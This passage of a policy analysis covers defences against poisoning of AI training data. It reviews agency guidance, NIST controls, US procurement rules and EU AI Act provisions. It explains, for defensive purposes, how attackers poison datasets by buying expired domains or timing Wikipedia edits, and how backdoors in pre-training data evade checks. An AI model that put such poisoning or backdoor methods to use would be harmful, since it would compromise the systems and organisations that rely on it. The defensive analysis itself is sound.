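The agencies tell organisations to sign the original version of their data and to have anyone who changes it sign the change. If a data scientist crops or flips a photograph to get more training examples and wants to keep the result, they add the new version as a separate entry with a note of what changed. If a model later malfunctions and someone traces the problem to a batch of images, the record shows who changed them and when. The agencies also ask for signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, and cite two that NIST standardised in 2024.

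These measures protect data from the moment the organisation takes it in. The agencies tell organisations to check "as much as possible" that a dataset is clean at that point, and then sign it. If the check misses poisoned data, these measures will protect that data too.

### Curated lists of web addresses

The agencies treat web data separately and divide it into three categories, which differ in whether anyone has looked at the data before the developer gets it and whether there is a trusted original to compare it with.

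| Kind of data | Example | Advice to the publisher | Advice to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated list of addresses | LAION-2B, COYO-700M | Attach a hash to each item, revisit the sites regularly, certify the dataset | Check each hash on download and discard what fails |
| Snapshot of a crowd-written site | Wikipedia | Copy pages in random order, or hold edits for review | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
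| Open web crawl | Common Crawl | None | Accept only what many sites agree on |

For curated lists, the main control is the hash check. Here is how it would work on one expired domain, with an invented site and invented hashes:

1. In March, a curator's program saves a photograph from the website of a small orchard, with the caption "a red apple". It computes the photograph's SHA-256 hash, which begins 7c1e, and the curator publishes the address, the caption and the hash together.
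2. In August, the orchard closes and its domain name lapses. An attacker buys the name and puts a picture of a company's logo at the same address.
3. In November, a developer's download program fetches the picture and computes its hash, which begins b804.
4. The program compares the two hashes, finds that they differ, and discards the picture along with its caption. The model never trains on either.

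The attacker controls the picture but can't edit the published hash. Trying random pictures until one matches is hopeless because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros.

Now suppose the orchard still owns its domain. In August its web host starts compressing photographs so that pages load faster. Visitors see the same apple, but the file's bytes have changed, so its hash has too. In November the developer's program finds the mismatch and discards the photograph, just as it discarded the attacker's logo. A hash shows only whether two files are identical, so the program cannot tell compression from replacement.

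The agencies tell developers to discard any data that fails verification, but don't mention how much harmless data this could remove. For CC-3M, it would remove most of the images that were still online.

The agencies also say that curators should revisit the listed sites periodically, check that anything new is clean, and remove or flag every item that has changed in any way. For LAION-5B, this would mean downloading five billion images repeatedly. Developers can only check hashes that someone has published, and COYO-700M, one of the agencies' examples, was not among the six datasets that adopted hashes after the study.

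### Crowd-written sites and open crawls

For sites like Wikipedia, the agencies pass on the two remedies that Carlini and colleagues had suggested to Wikimedia, both of which force an attacker to keep a bad edit on the page for longer. The first is to copy the articles in random order. If the snapshot takes a day, an edit that lasts ten minutes then has less than a 1% chance of being copied. The second is to freeze each article's text until trusted editors have reviewed recent changes, so that the timing of an edit hardly matters.

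The agencies acknowledge that review only works if the reviewers can recognise a malicious edit. Reviewers might well miss one that reads normally to a person but affects what a machine learns. A developer following the advice also has to find a snapshot that "a trusted party" has verified, and the agencies don't name anyone who does this.

The agencies are most pessimistic about open web crawls, which have no curator to spot a bad page and no original version to hash. The size of a change doesn't help detect tampering either, because a page's owner can legitimately rewrite all of it overnight. The agencies also reject drawing up a list of trustworthy domains, which they consider too ad hoc.

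As an alternative, the agencies suggest checking for agreement between sites. A developer could accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. If the threshold were 20 sites, an attacker would have to control 20. The agencies don't suggest a number, and any threshold would remove material that appears in only one place, such as a local newspaper's own photographs, while keeping stock pictures that hundreds of sites have copied. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies tell developers to remove duplicates because they distort the model. A developer who does both has to count the copies before deleting them.

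The agencies conclude that organisations that cannot afford to check crawled data properly should not use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. This condition is very strict, and few organisations could honestly say they meet it. It does not stop anyone from using a model that another company trained on crawled data. The agencies warn about such models too, but rely on assurances from the supplier.

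### Firm demands in soft wording

The document's strictest instruction is that anyone who opens the training-data database for a training run should verify its certificate each time. If the check fails, they should "abort the training" and audit the whole database to find out what has changed. Aborting wastes little computing if the check comes before the most compute-intensive part of the run.

The word "certificate" is slightly unclear. It normally means a file that identifies the owner of a signing key, and these files expire on a set date. Taken literally, the rule could halt a training run just because a certificate had expired. The agencies presumably mean that the signatures on the data must also be valid, since checking them would reveal tampering.

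The agencies' other main recommendation is that organisations "strongly consider" requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that these are free from known compromised data. Foundation model developers should also give assurances about their data and sources, and buyers should be cautious if they don't.

Because the certification covers only "known" poisoned data, a supplier that has never looked for any can truthfully sign it. The agencies ask dataset curators to do something much harder, which is to certify that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. No one could promise that about billions of captions copied from the web, and the agencies qualify the request with "to the best of their ability".

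The guidance qualifies its recommendations throughout. Organisations should use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible", and an append-only database "where feasible". Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because circumstances vary and a rule without exceptions would be absurd for a small company with one spreadsheet of customer records. But an auditor would struggle to show that anyone had violated advice worded this way.

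The agencies say developers of foundation models must make "every effort" to remove malicious data, but they call filtering a best-effort endeavour. They say research is still evolving and it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods. Their most promising suggestion on filtering is that developers attest to the methods they used and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. This would give buyers more to examine than a signature. Unfortunately, the agencies say only that developers should "ideally" do this.

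The agencies list several techniques for removing poisoned data or limiting its effect. They want developers to clean the data before every training or fine-tuning run, and like NIST they suggest combining several models. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, which they say works only if there are few of them. This assumes that the share of poisoned data matters more than the absolute amount. The agencies set no thresholds for any of these techniques.

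Some of this was slightly out of date when it was published. The reference list cites the earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had come out two months before.

### Australia's supply-chain guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) is broader in scope but covers data in less depth. It deals with the data, models, software, hardware and services that an organisation might get from outside to run AI. For each risk, it gives a "key question" and a set of precautions. For conventional data security, it only refers readers to the May document.

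Seven agencies signed the March 2026 revision, one each from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was represented by the NSA. CISA and the FBI signed the May 2025 document but not the revision. The official summary of changes, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), highlights new advice on quarantining outside data and testing models.

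The revised guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partners, which keeps its original publication date, tells organisations to quarantine external data on dedicated, isolated systems and scan it with automated tools for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The data should move to internal systems only after it has passed "a base level of security", which the agencies don't define. Isolation works well to contain hidden malware, which can do damage as soon as someone opens the file, but poisoned data does its damage during training, so only the scan protects against it.

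The new advice for models is to test their performance at the start and then periodically, and to compare the results with what the organisation expects. The agencies warn that this comparison is worthless if someone has also poisoned the reference data. They also suggest keeping a registry of approved model versions, so that organisations test a supplier's updates before using them. These tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, but they may catch cruder attacks.

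Both editions warn that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and cannot detect changes made before publication. If a volunteer adds 500 false records to a public dataset in May and the maintainer publishes it with hashes in June, the false records will pass the check in every unaltered copy.

The first practice in the May 2025 document tells organisations to track provenance now, but the agencies say that methods for recording every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. An organisation can partly follow the advice today by logging what happens to data inside its own systems. For changes made before the data arrived, it depends on records that suppliers mostly don't keep yet.

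### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the datasets, models and software that make up an AI system. It is modelled on the software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, companies can search their lists to see which of their products contain it. An AIBOM could make the same search possible for data, so that if researchers found a backdoor in a public dataset, a hospital with good records could quickly check whether any of its models had been trained on it.

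The October 2025 edition described AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) only as an emerging tool that might help in future. In the revised edition, the agencies tell organisations to "require and maintain" an AIBOM and a software bill of materials, or equivalent documentation. They also advise choosing models whose documentation lists the training data sources and known limitations. The revised edition keeps the older sentence describing bills of materials for AI as still "emerging", even though the agencies now tell organisations to require them.

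The agencies don't specify which fields an AIBOM must contain or how detailed it should be. "Public web data, 2024" and a list of 40,000 files with a hash for each could both count as listing the sources, but only the second would let anyone verify the data. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's copy of the revised text, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, links to a concrete format, the machine learning bill of materials from CycloneDX, a standard for such lists.

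A reproducible build is a more ambitious version of the same idea. The developer releases a model's components with instructions for assembling them, and the user builds the model and compares its checksum (a short code computed from the file) with the developer's. This is a strong check in principle, but rebuilding a large model means paying to train it again, which defeats the purpose of getting it from someone else.

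### Turning the guidance into questions for suppliers

The agencies map most of the risks to codes in NIST's taxonomy. They assign data poisoning the five codes that concern poisoned data, from NISTAML.012 to NISTAML.024, and assign direct modification of a model three others. They give low-quality and biased data no code because it is not an intentional attack. This is tidier than the May 2025 document, which puts bias, duplicates and sabotage side by side.

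The agencies attach the codes to the risks but not to the precautions, and all five kinds of data poisoning share one list of precautions. A reader can find that the code for a backdoor is NISTAML.023, but the guidance does not show whether quarantine, hashing or performance testing is the right response to it.

The mapping is still useful in procurement. In the revision, the agencies now advise buyers to use the risks and precautions when deciding what to ask of a vendor, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* repeats this advice. The key question on poisoning is how the organisation ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data. A buyer can ask a supplier this almost word for word and attach the codes.

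The agencies also advise buyers to write security requirements into their contracts, and mention audit rights as one possibility. Each organisation can decide which measures to put first, based on its own risk assessment.

### Are adversaries already poisoning training data?

Besides giving advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre states in its guidance, in a box headed "Case study", that "joint reporting on AI data security" has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. The October 2025 edition added that around 25% of organisations had been victims, according to other research from that year. The March 2026 revision changed "around 25%" to "several organisations" but kept the sentence about adversaries, so seven more agencies have now put their names to it.

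The joint reporting is most likely the May 2025 document, which the October edition elsewhere calls the "joint AI data security publication". No other document fits the description as well. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners reported no cases of poisoning in it. They described how split-view and frontrunning poisoning work, gave the costs, and called both viable threats. Their main evidence was a paper by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that the attacks were feasible and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had poisoned a web-scale dataset in the real world.

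The nearest thing to a confirmation is a general sentence in the May document: "Malicious actors employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process". In context, this reads as an explanation of what poisoning is. The passage's sources include NIST's taxonomy, whose 2025 edition contains a few real incidents, such as the ransomware samples that misled VirusTotal. Those incidents are years old, so they are poor support for the word "already". The word "confirmed" looks like a mistake made when one official text summarised another.

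The 25% figure probably comes from a survey published in September 2025 by IO, a company that sells a security compliance platform, though this is an inference from the timing and the number. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers in the US and the UK, and 26%, or about 780 people, said that data poisoning had hit their organisation. Infosecurity Magazine presented the managers' answers as a fact about companies in its headline, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

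There is good reason to doubt the number, because the survey shows what managers believe, and it isn't clear how so many of them could have known about poisoning, which the Australian guidance warns can be hard to detect. Some respondents may have been thinking simply of bad data, or of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that a finished model reads. IO also sells products to worried security managers, which is a reason to want better evidence, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

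The agencies removed other survey percentages in the same revision. The 13% of organisations that had reported breaches of their AI systems, for example, also became "several organisations". The change therefore looks more like a decision to stop quoting survey figures in general than a sign that the agencies came to share these doubts.

The agencies may know of cases that they cannot publish. The NSA and its Australian counterpart are intelligence agencies, and a foreign government that poisoned a dataset would probably not announce it. But the guidance credits joint reporting and does not suggest that it relies on secret evidence. Public evidence shows that the attacks are cheap and practical, but it includes no documented case to support the official claim that they are already happening.

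## Which measures bind US federal agencies and their suppliers?

The joint guidance is voluntary, even for the federal agencies it addresses. Their binding duties come from a law on the security of government computer systems, the annual defence authorisation act, and the terms of their contracts. Most of these rules concern computers and software in general, so they protect training data only if an agency decides to apply them to it. Congress named data poisoning in the defence act for fiscal 2026, but the Pentagon still has to turn that into contract rules, and the act sets no deadline.

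### How NIST's controls become mandatory

NIST cannot itself give other agencies orders, but the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires them to meet certain security standards. One of these, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose their safeguards from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand controls. A control is a safeguard written as a requirement, such as keeping a log of who changed a file. Separate rules cover national security systems, such as those that handle classified information.

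An agency with a new system goes through roughly these steps:

1. It rates the system low, moderate or high, depending on how much harm a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.
2. It takes the baseline for that rating, which is NIST's starting set of controls.
3. It tailors the baseline by adding controls, dropping those that don't apply and filling in the blanks that NIST left in the wording.
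4. Assessors check the controls, and a senior official decides whether the system may run.

FISMA also covers systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, and the agency passes the controls on to the contractor through the contract. FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, has also long drawn on SP 800-53. If a company supplies a model that the agency runs on its own servers, the agency has to secure the system, and the company has to do only what the contract requires.

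### The two controls that could reach training data

SI-7, "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity", requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes, usually by comparing hashes. SR-4, "Provenance", requires it to keep records of the origin and history of systems, their components and associated data. Together, these controls cover much of what the cyber agencies recommend for training data.

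But the organisation itself fills in which information SI-7 protects and which systems and data SR-4 covers. An agency that lists only "operating system files and application code" under SI-7 can comply fully without ever checking its fine-tuning data. If it adds "all fine-tuning datasets", SI-7 requires it to check the integrity of those too. The agency also fills in what staff must do when a check fails.

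NIST put SI-7 in the moderate and high baselines but left SR-4 out of every baseline, so an agency has to keep provenance records under SR-4 only if it chooses to add the control.

A bigger limitation, which no wording in the blanks would fix, is that an agency that buys a trained model rarely receives its training data. The pre-training data stays on the developer's machines, outside the system that the agency's official approves. The agency can use SI-7 to check that nobody has altered the model's weights since delivery, but a model that learned a backdoor in training will still pass that check.

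### NIST's overlays for AI systems

A control overlay is a selection of standard controls adapted to one kind of system. It can set values that the controls leave open, add technical advice and include controls that the baseline omits, so it is the obvious way to apply SP 800-53 to training data. NIST began developing overlays for AI in 2025 under the name COSAiS. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project COSIS to comply with the order on "super intelligence".

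According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* (2025), the overlays will cover specific components such as "training and test data, model weights and configuration settings". NIST has proposed overlays for five use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers.

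The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. Its method starts from the attack taxonomy. The drafters match each attack to controls in SP 800-53, set aside the controls that a moderate-rated system should already have, and tailor the rest to the use case. The outline has eleven worked examples, each with the attack codes it addresses. Most of them touch on data, and the table gives five:

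| Control | What the outline adds about data | Attack codes (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Limit automated accounts to specific datasets | .011, .013 |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Include data and pipeline settings in the recorded setup | .024, .026 |
| SA-11(2), threat modelling | Track weaknesses in datasets as well as in models and tools | .013, .022, .05, .051 |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | Consider setting acceptable levels of trust and reliability for training data | .022 |
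| SI-4(2), real-time monitoring | Track interactions with all datasets and detect attempts at poisoning | .031 |

The advice on access is the most practical. If the account that runs a training job can read only three approved datasets, an intruder who takes over that account cannot make the job train on a fourth. The quality metric would be stronger with a numerical threshold. The outline tells organisations not to deploy models that miss their metrics, but each organisation sets its own threshold, and the outline gives no example of what a trustworthy dataset would score.

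The codes need more work. Only the monitoring example's text mentions poisoning by name, but its code, NISTAML.031, is for a privacy attack. The metric for training data has the code for evasion, which means fooling a trained model with altered inputs. None of the eleven examples cites NISTAML.023, the code for backdoor poisoning.

NIST warns that the examples are incomplete and names nearly 50 further controls for possible inclusion. These include SI-7, an addition to SI-7 that automates the response to a failed check, SR-4, and a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The list also includes automatic voltage controls, so it is probably best read as a preliminary selection from the catalogue.

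In one of the outline's two test cases, an employer uses a model to screen résumés and updates it after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. Clean-label poisoning is possible because applicants write the résumés and the employer supplies the outcomes. Restricting inputs to trusted sources wouldn't help much, because the system is meant to read documents from strangers.

In January, NIST planned to release drafts of the general and predictive AI volumes by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. In October, the project page still listed the January outline as its newest document. The volume for AI developers, who assemble the training data, is fourth in the planned order. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

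Even the finished overlays will not automatically be mandatory. The outline lets each organisation apply the controls "on an as-needed basis", so an overlay would affect an agency's suppliers only after the agency adopted it.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing the Cyber AI Profile, a document more general than the overlays. It is based on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The Profile helps an organisation decide which outcomes to prioritise, while the overlays are intended to specify which controls to use.

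Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Training data belongs mostly in the first area, but it also matters in the second, since a company may rely on a security product without knowing what its maker trained it on. Participants at NIST's preparatory sessions raised this concern. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list their takeaways, which include a "need to understand how 3rd party tools were trained" and a call for more transparency in the supply chain.

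The Profile is at an early stage. The roadmap in the January slides still includes an initial public draft, a third public workshop and possibly a second preliminary draft before the final version. Megas and colleagues offer the Profile as guidance that supplements existing frameworks, so contractors don't have to follow it unless a contract refers to it.

### Secure development and the lost attestation rule

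SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, is the NIST text that deals most directly with poisoned training data. It adapts NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI and large foundation models. Under its practice PW.3, developers should check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it to train or fine-tune a model, and track the data's provenance where they know it.

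PW.3 goes further than SI-7 because it covers the state of the data before anyone hashes it. It also applies to the developer, who has the data. NIST added the practice specifically for AI, and the general framework, SP 800-218, has no equivalent. But PW.3 is voluntary, and like the joint guidance it sets no threshold for treating a dataset as suspicious. NIST (2025) has suggested mapping its practices to the SP 800-53 controls to help AI developers, again with the qualifier "resources pending".

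For a while, this text could plausibly have become binding. Two White House memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16, required agencies to get a signed attestation from software producers before using their products. The attestation form drew on SP 800-218, and the government could have extended it to the AI practices. As it stood, the form's provenance item concerned code and third-party software components, so a supplier could have signed it honestly without examining any training data.

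On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew both memoranda. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the withdrawal ended the government-wide mandate.

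Agencies still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the attestation form and may write contracts that let them request a software bill of materials. Vought refers them to SP 800-218 "and associated appendices" for further options, but doesn't mention SP 800-218A by name, or training data at all.

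Vought's complaint has some merit, since a form that every supplier signs and hardly anyone checks may well do little for security. But each agency now has to think to ask about training data on its own, and an agency that doesn't know about PW.3 is unlikely to put it in a contract.

### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026

Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It contains two sections on AI security that are easy to confuse.

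Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own practices. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI law, required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address threats including model tampering, supply chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a model file. It must also set standards for testing and auditing systems so that they withstand "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Such a policy could cover training data, but the section does not mention poisoning or provenance.

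In Section 1513, which covers procurement, Congress did name poisoning. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, covering supply chain risks such as "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". The definition of the protected technology includes "data used in the development of such system", so training data is clearly covered, whereas SI-7 covers it only if an agency lists it. Provenance doesn't appear in this section either.

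The statute addresses data poisoning in section 1513, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* places it under section 1512. The difference matters to suppliers because section 1513's requirements are supposed to be included in their contracts, while section 1512 governs the department's internal policy.

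The Pentagon must amend its procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The framework will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department. Congress wanted the most capable systems to have the strictest requirements, with protection similar to that of national security systems. It also told the Pentagon to keep the rules narrowly tailored and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. A contractor could cite these instructions to argue that a full audit of its training data is excessive.

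Congress set no deadline for the framework or for the change to the regulations. It asked only for a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The framework must include its own timetable, so the timetable won't be known until the framework is written.

Congress asked the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as feasible, by extending existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* reads the section as directing the Pentagon to put the framework into CMMC, though the statute is a little looser than that. CMMC is an awkward starting point because NIST wrote the requirements behind it mainly to keep information confidential, whereas poisoning compromises the integrity of data.

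CMMC's future is now uncertain. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its second phase, which would have introduced assessments by outside firms from 10 November. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) treats the first phase, in which contractors assess themselves, separately from the suspension. By late October the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). An AI framework that depends on CMMC may have to wait until these changes are settled.

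The Pentagon also had to report to Congress on its AI security practices by 31 August 2026. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still outstanding. The Pentagon does not seem to have published the policy under section 1512 or the framework under section 1513, though it may have circulated either internally.

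Two other measures are further from binding anyone. Section 6601 of the same act requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). Poisoning would be a natural topic, but the guidance would not be binding and part of it may be classified. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements for large defence AI contractors, together with voluntary guidance, in October 2026. Because this is only a bill, it places no obligations on contractors.

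### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the government buys commercial products. Its new AI clause has moved faster than the other federal measures, going from a first draft to a usable contract term in seven months.

GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. Suppliers disliked much of it, including a flat ban on foreign components that would have applied to open-source models. GSA published a much-revised draft in June. In the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments until 3 August and left open whether it would go through formal rulemaking or use a deviation,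 which lets an agency use contract terms that depart from its published regulations without waiting for a formal rule.

GSA chose to introduce its AI contract clause through a deviation, which now applies. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on 1 October that contracting officers could use the deviation immediately, while Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave 19 October as its effective date. A law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, calls the clause's wording final, although GSA could still change it in a formal rulemaking.

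The General Services Administration's (GSA) proposed clause mostly protects the government's data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June draft in detail. The draft applied when a large language model processed government data, meaning what officials put into the model and what came out. Contractors had to keep this data separate from other customers' data, delete it at the end of the contract and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not use it to train or improve their models.

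As a side effect, the ban on training helps protect integrity, because an attacker who gets poisoned text into an agency's files cannot rely on the supplier to train the next version of the model on it. But this blocks only one minor route for poisoning. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft did not require suppliers to check their own training data for poisoning or to record where it came from.

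The draft came closest to addressing training-data integrity in its rules on "Unbiased AI". These required contractors to ensure that the model was truthful and did not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideology, and they listed training-data selection and fine-tuning among the ways to introduce such manipulation. The government could run automated tests without warning, using undisclosed benchmarks. A crudely poisoned model might fail these tests, but a backdoored one would most likely pass.

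Contractors also had to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model. If they found that a change might make the model less truthful or raise safety concerns, they generally had seven days to report it. These duties would help an agency after a supplier discovers poisoning, but not if the supplier never checks for it.

The June draft tried to bind an unusually wide range of companies. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that its requirements flowed down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might have no part in the main contract. It had separate terms for each of these four roles. Pullin and colleagues add that some of these companies may not know they are supporting federal work. It is hard to see how a small contractor could get a signature from the developer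 of a free model it downloaded.

The June draft replaced the ban on foreign technology with a duty to "maximize the use of" models under American jurisdiction and control. It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones, if they brought no risk of foreign control. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still objected in August to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Where a model comes from is a poor substitute for checking its data, because an American developer can also download an attacker's images from an expired domain.

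Before issuing the October version, GSA made further changes that industry had asked for, so details of the June draft may no longer apply. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, found mixed reactions to the October version among suppliers, with relief among earlier critics but also worries about how the clause would work in practice.

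### One sale under the current rules

Suppose a small company downloads an open foundation model and fine-tunes it on 60,000 old letters licensed from insurers. It sells the resulting model through a GSA contract to a civilian agency, which will use it to sort letters from the public. The company hosts the model itself, and the agency has rated the system moderate-impact. The table lists what the company must be able to show about data today.

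| Text | Force in this sale | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, through the contract | Binding | Integrity checks on the information listed under SI-7; provenance only if the agency added SR-4 |
| GSA clause | Binding if it is in the contract | Proper handling of the agency's letters, and no training on them (June draft) |
| White House memorandum M-26-05 | Binds the agency | An attestation or software bill of materials, if the contract requires one |
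| SP 800-218A, practice PW.3 | Voluntary | Poisoning checks and provenance, if the contract cites it |
| Overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Drafts | Nothing |
| Defence act, section 1513 | Defence contracts only | Nothing |

The company could easily do more than this for the 60,000 letters. It knows which insurer supplied each batch, and it can hash the files when they arrive and have someone look for odd clusters of labels. If the agency asked about these measures, the company might be able to answer in two pages.

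The foundation model is much harder to verify. The company can check its copy against the hash on the developer's site, but it usually can't find out what was in the pre-training data, let alone test it. If somebody had planted a backdoor in that data, the company could pass every binding check in the table and still deliver a model that misfiles any letter containing a certain phrase.

The agency could get better protection without waiting for new law by adding SR-4, listing the fine-tuning data under SI-7, citing PW.3 in the contract, and requiring an AI bill of materials that identifies the foundation model by its hash. These steps would protect the letters fairly well. For the pre-training data, they would mostly produce a written admission that the supplier doesn't know its provenance, which would at least give the agency a reason to limit what the model may do without a human check.

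If the buyer were the Pentagon, section 1513 would eventually apply. The technology it protects includes the data used to develop the system, which on a plain reading covers the foundation model's pre-training data. It would bind the company selling the model, because that company holds the contract, but not the foundation model's developer, unless the developer had its own defence agreement. The Pentagon will have to decide whether the seller must vouch for data it has never seen. If the seller must, few small contractors could keep building on open models.

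## What do European law and standards require?

Most American rules on training data apply only to companies that sell to the government. The European Union's AI Act also covers private sales, and it mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15(5) requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems to take measures against poisoning, but nobody has to comply until December 2027, and the technical standard that should supply the details is still a draft. Developers of foundation models already have duties under other articles, mostly covering documentation and general cybersecurity. The most specific European text on web data is a voluntary code from the United Kingdom.

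### Article 15(5), the provision on poisoning

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, based on how risky their use is, and for general-purpose models, based on what the models can do. A system is high-risk if it is used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, or is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

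Article 15(5), in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. The attacks that the provider's technical solutions must address include attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). The provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" each kind of attack, but only "where appropriate".

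That qualifier is reasonable up to a point, since a company that trains a small model on readings from its own machines faces little risk from expired domains. But the article has no test for deciding what is appropriate, and it doesn't mention hashes, signatures, provenance records or any limit on suspicious data. A provider and a regulator could therefore read it in good faith and disagree about whether a system complies.

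The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also slightly unclear. Someone who buys an expired domain legally owns the page, but the developer never authorised them to change the training set, so the article presumably covers split-view poisoning. An employee who has legitimate access to the data and secretly alters it is harder to describe as a third party. The list of attacks isn't limited to those by third parties, so a cautious provider would plan for insiders as well.

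The mention of pre-trained components matters to companies that build on someone else's model. For example, an EU firm that fine-tunes an open foundation model to score loan applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then address the possibility that someone poisoned the foundation model, even though it has never seen the pre-training data. The EU has already put this duty on the seller, while the Pentagon has yet to decide whether to require the same of its suppliers. The EU duty is qualified by "where appropriate", however, which may end up meaning "where feasible".

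Errors that no attacker caused fall under a separate paragraph, Article 15(4), which covers faults and inconsistencies. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a provider that finds 300 wrong labels often can't tell whether somebody planted them.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, compares these provisions with the research literature and finds shortcomings in them. The word "robustness" is one source of confusion. According to the paper, machine learning researchers use it to mean resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, including changes that come from the training data, whether or not an attacker caused them. The AI Act instead covers poisoning under cybersecurity, in a separate paragraph from robustness.

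### Article 10, on data governance

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training, validation and testing data properly. Their practices must cover how they collected the data, where it came from, and how they prepared it, for example by labelling or cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

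Article 10 is mainly about quality and bias, and it does not mention tampering. A careful attacker could insert false data that looks relevant, representative and complete. Still, the records of origin that the article requires would also help a provider comply with Article 15(5).

### What reaches the developer of a foundation model

Articles 10 and 15 do not apply to a foundation model on its own. The Act calls such models "general-purpose AI models" and regulates them in a separate chapter, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model.

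| Provision | Who has to comply | What it requires for training data | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
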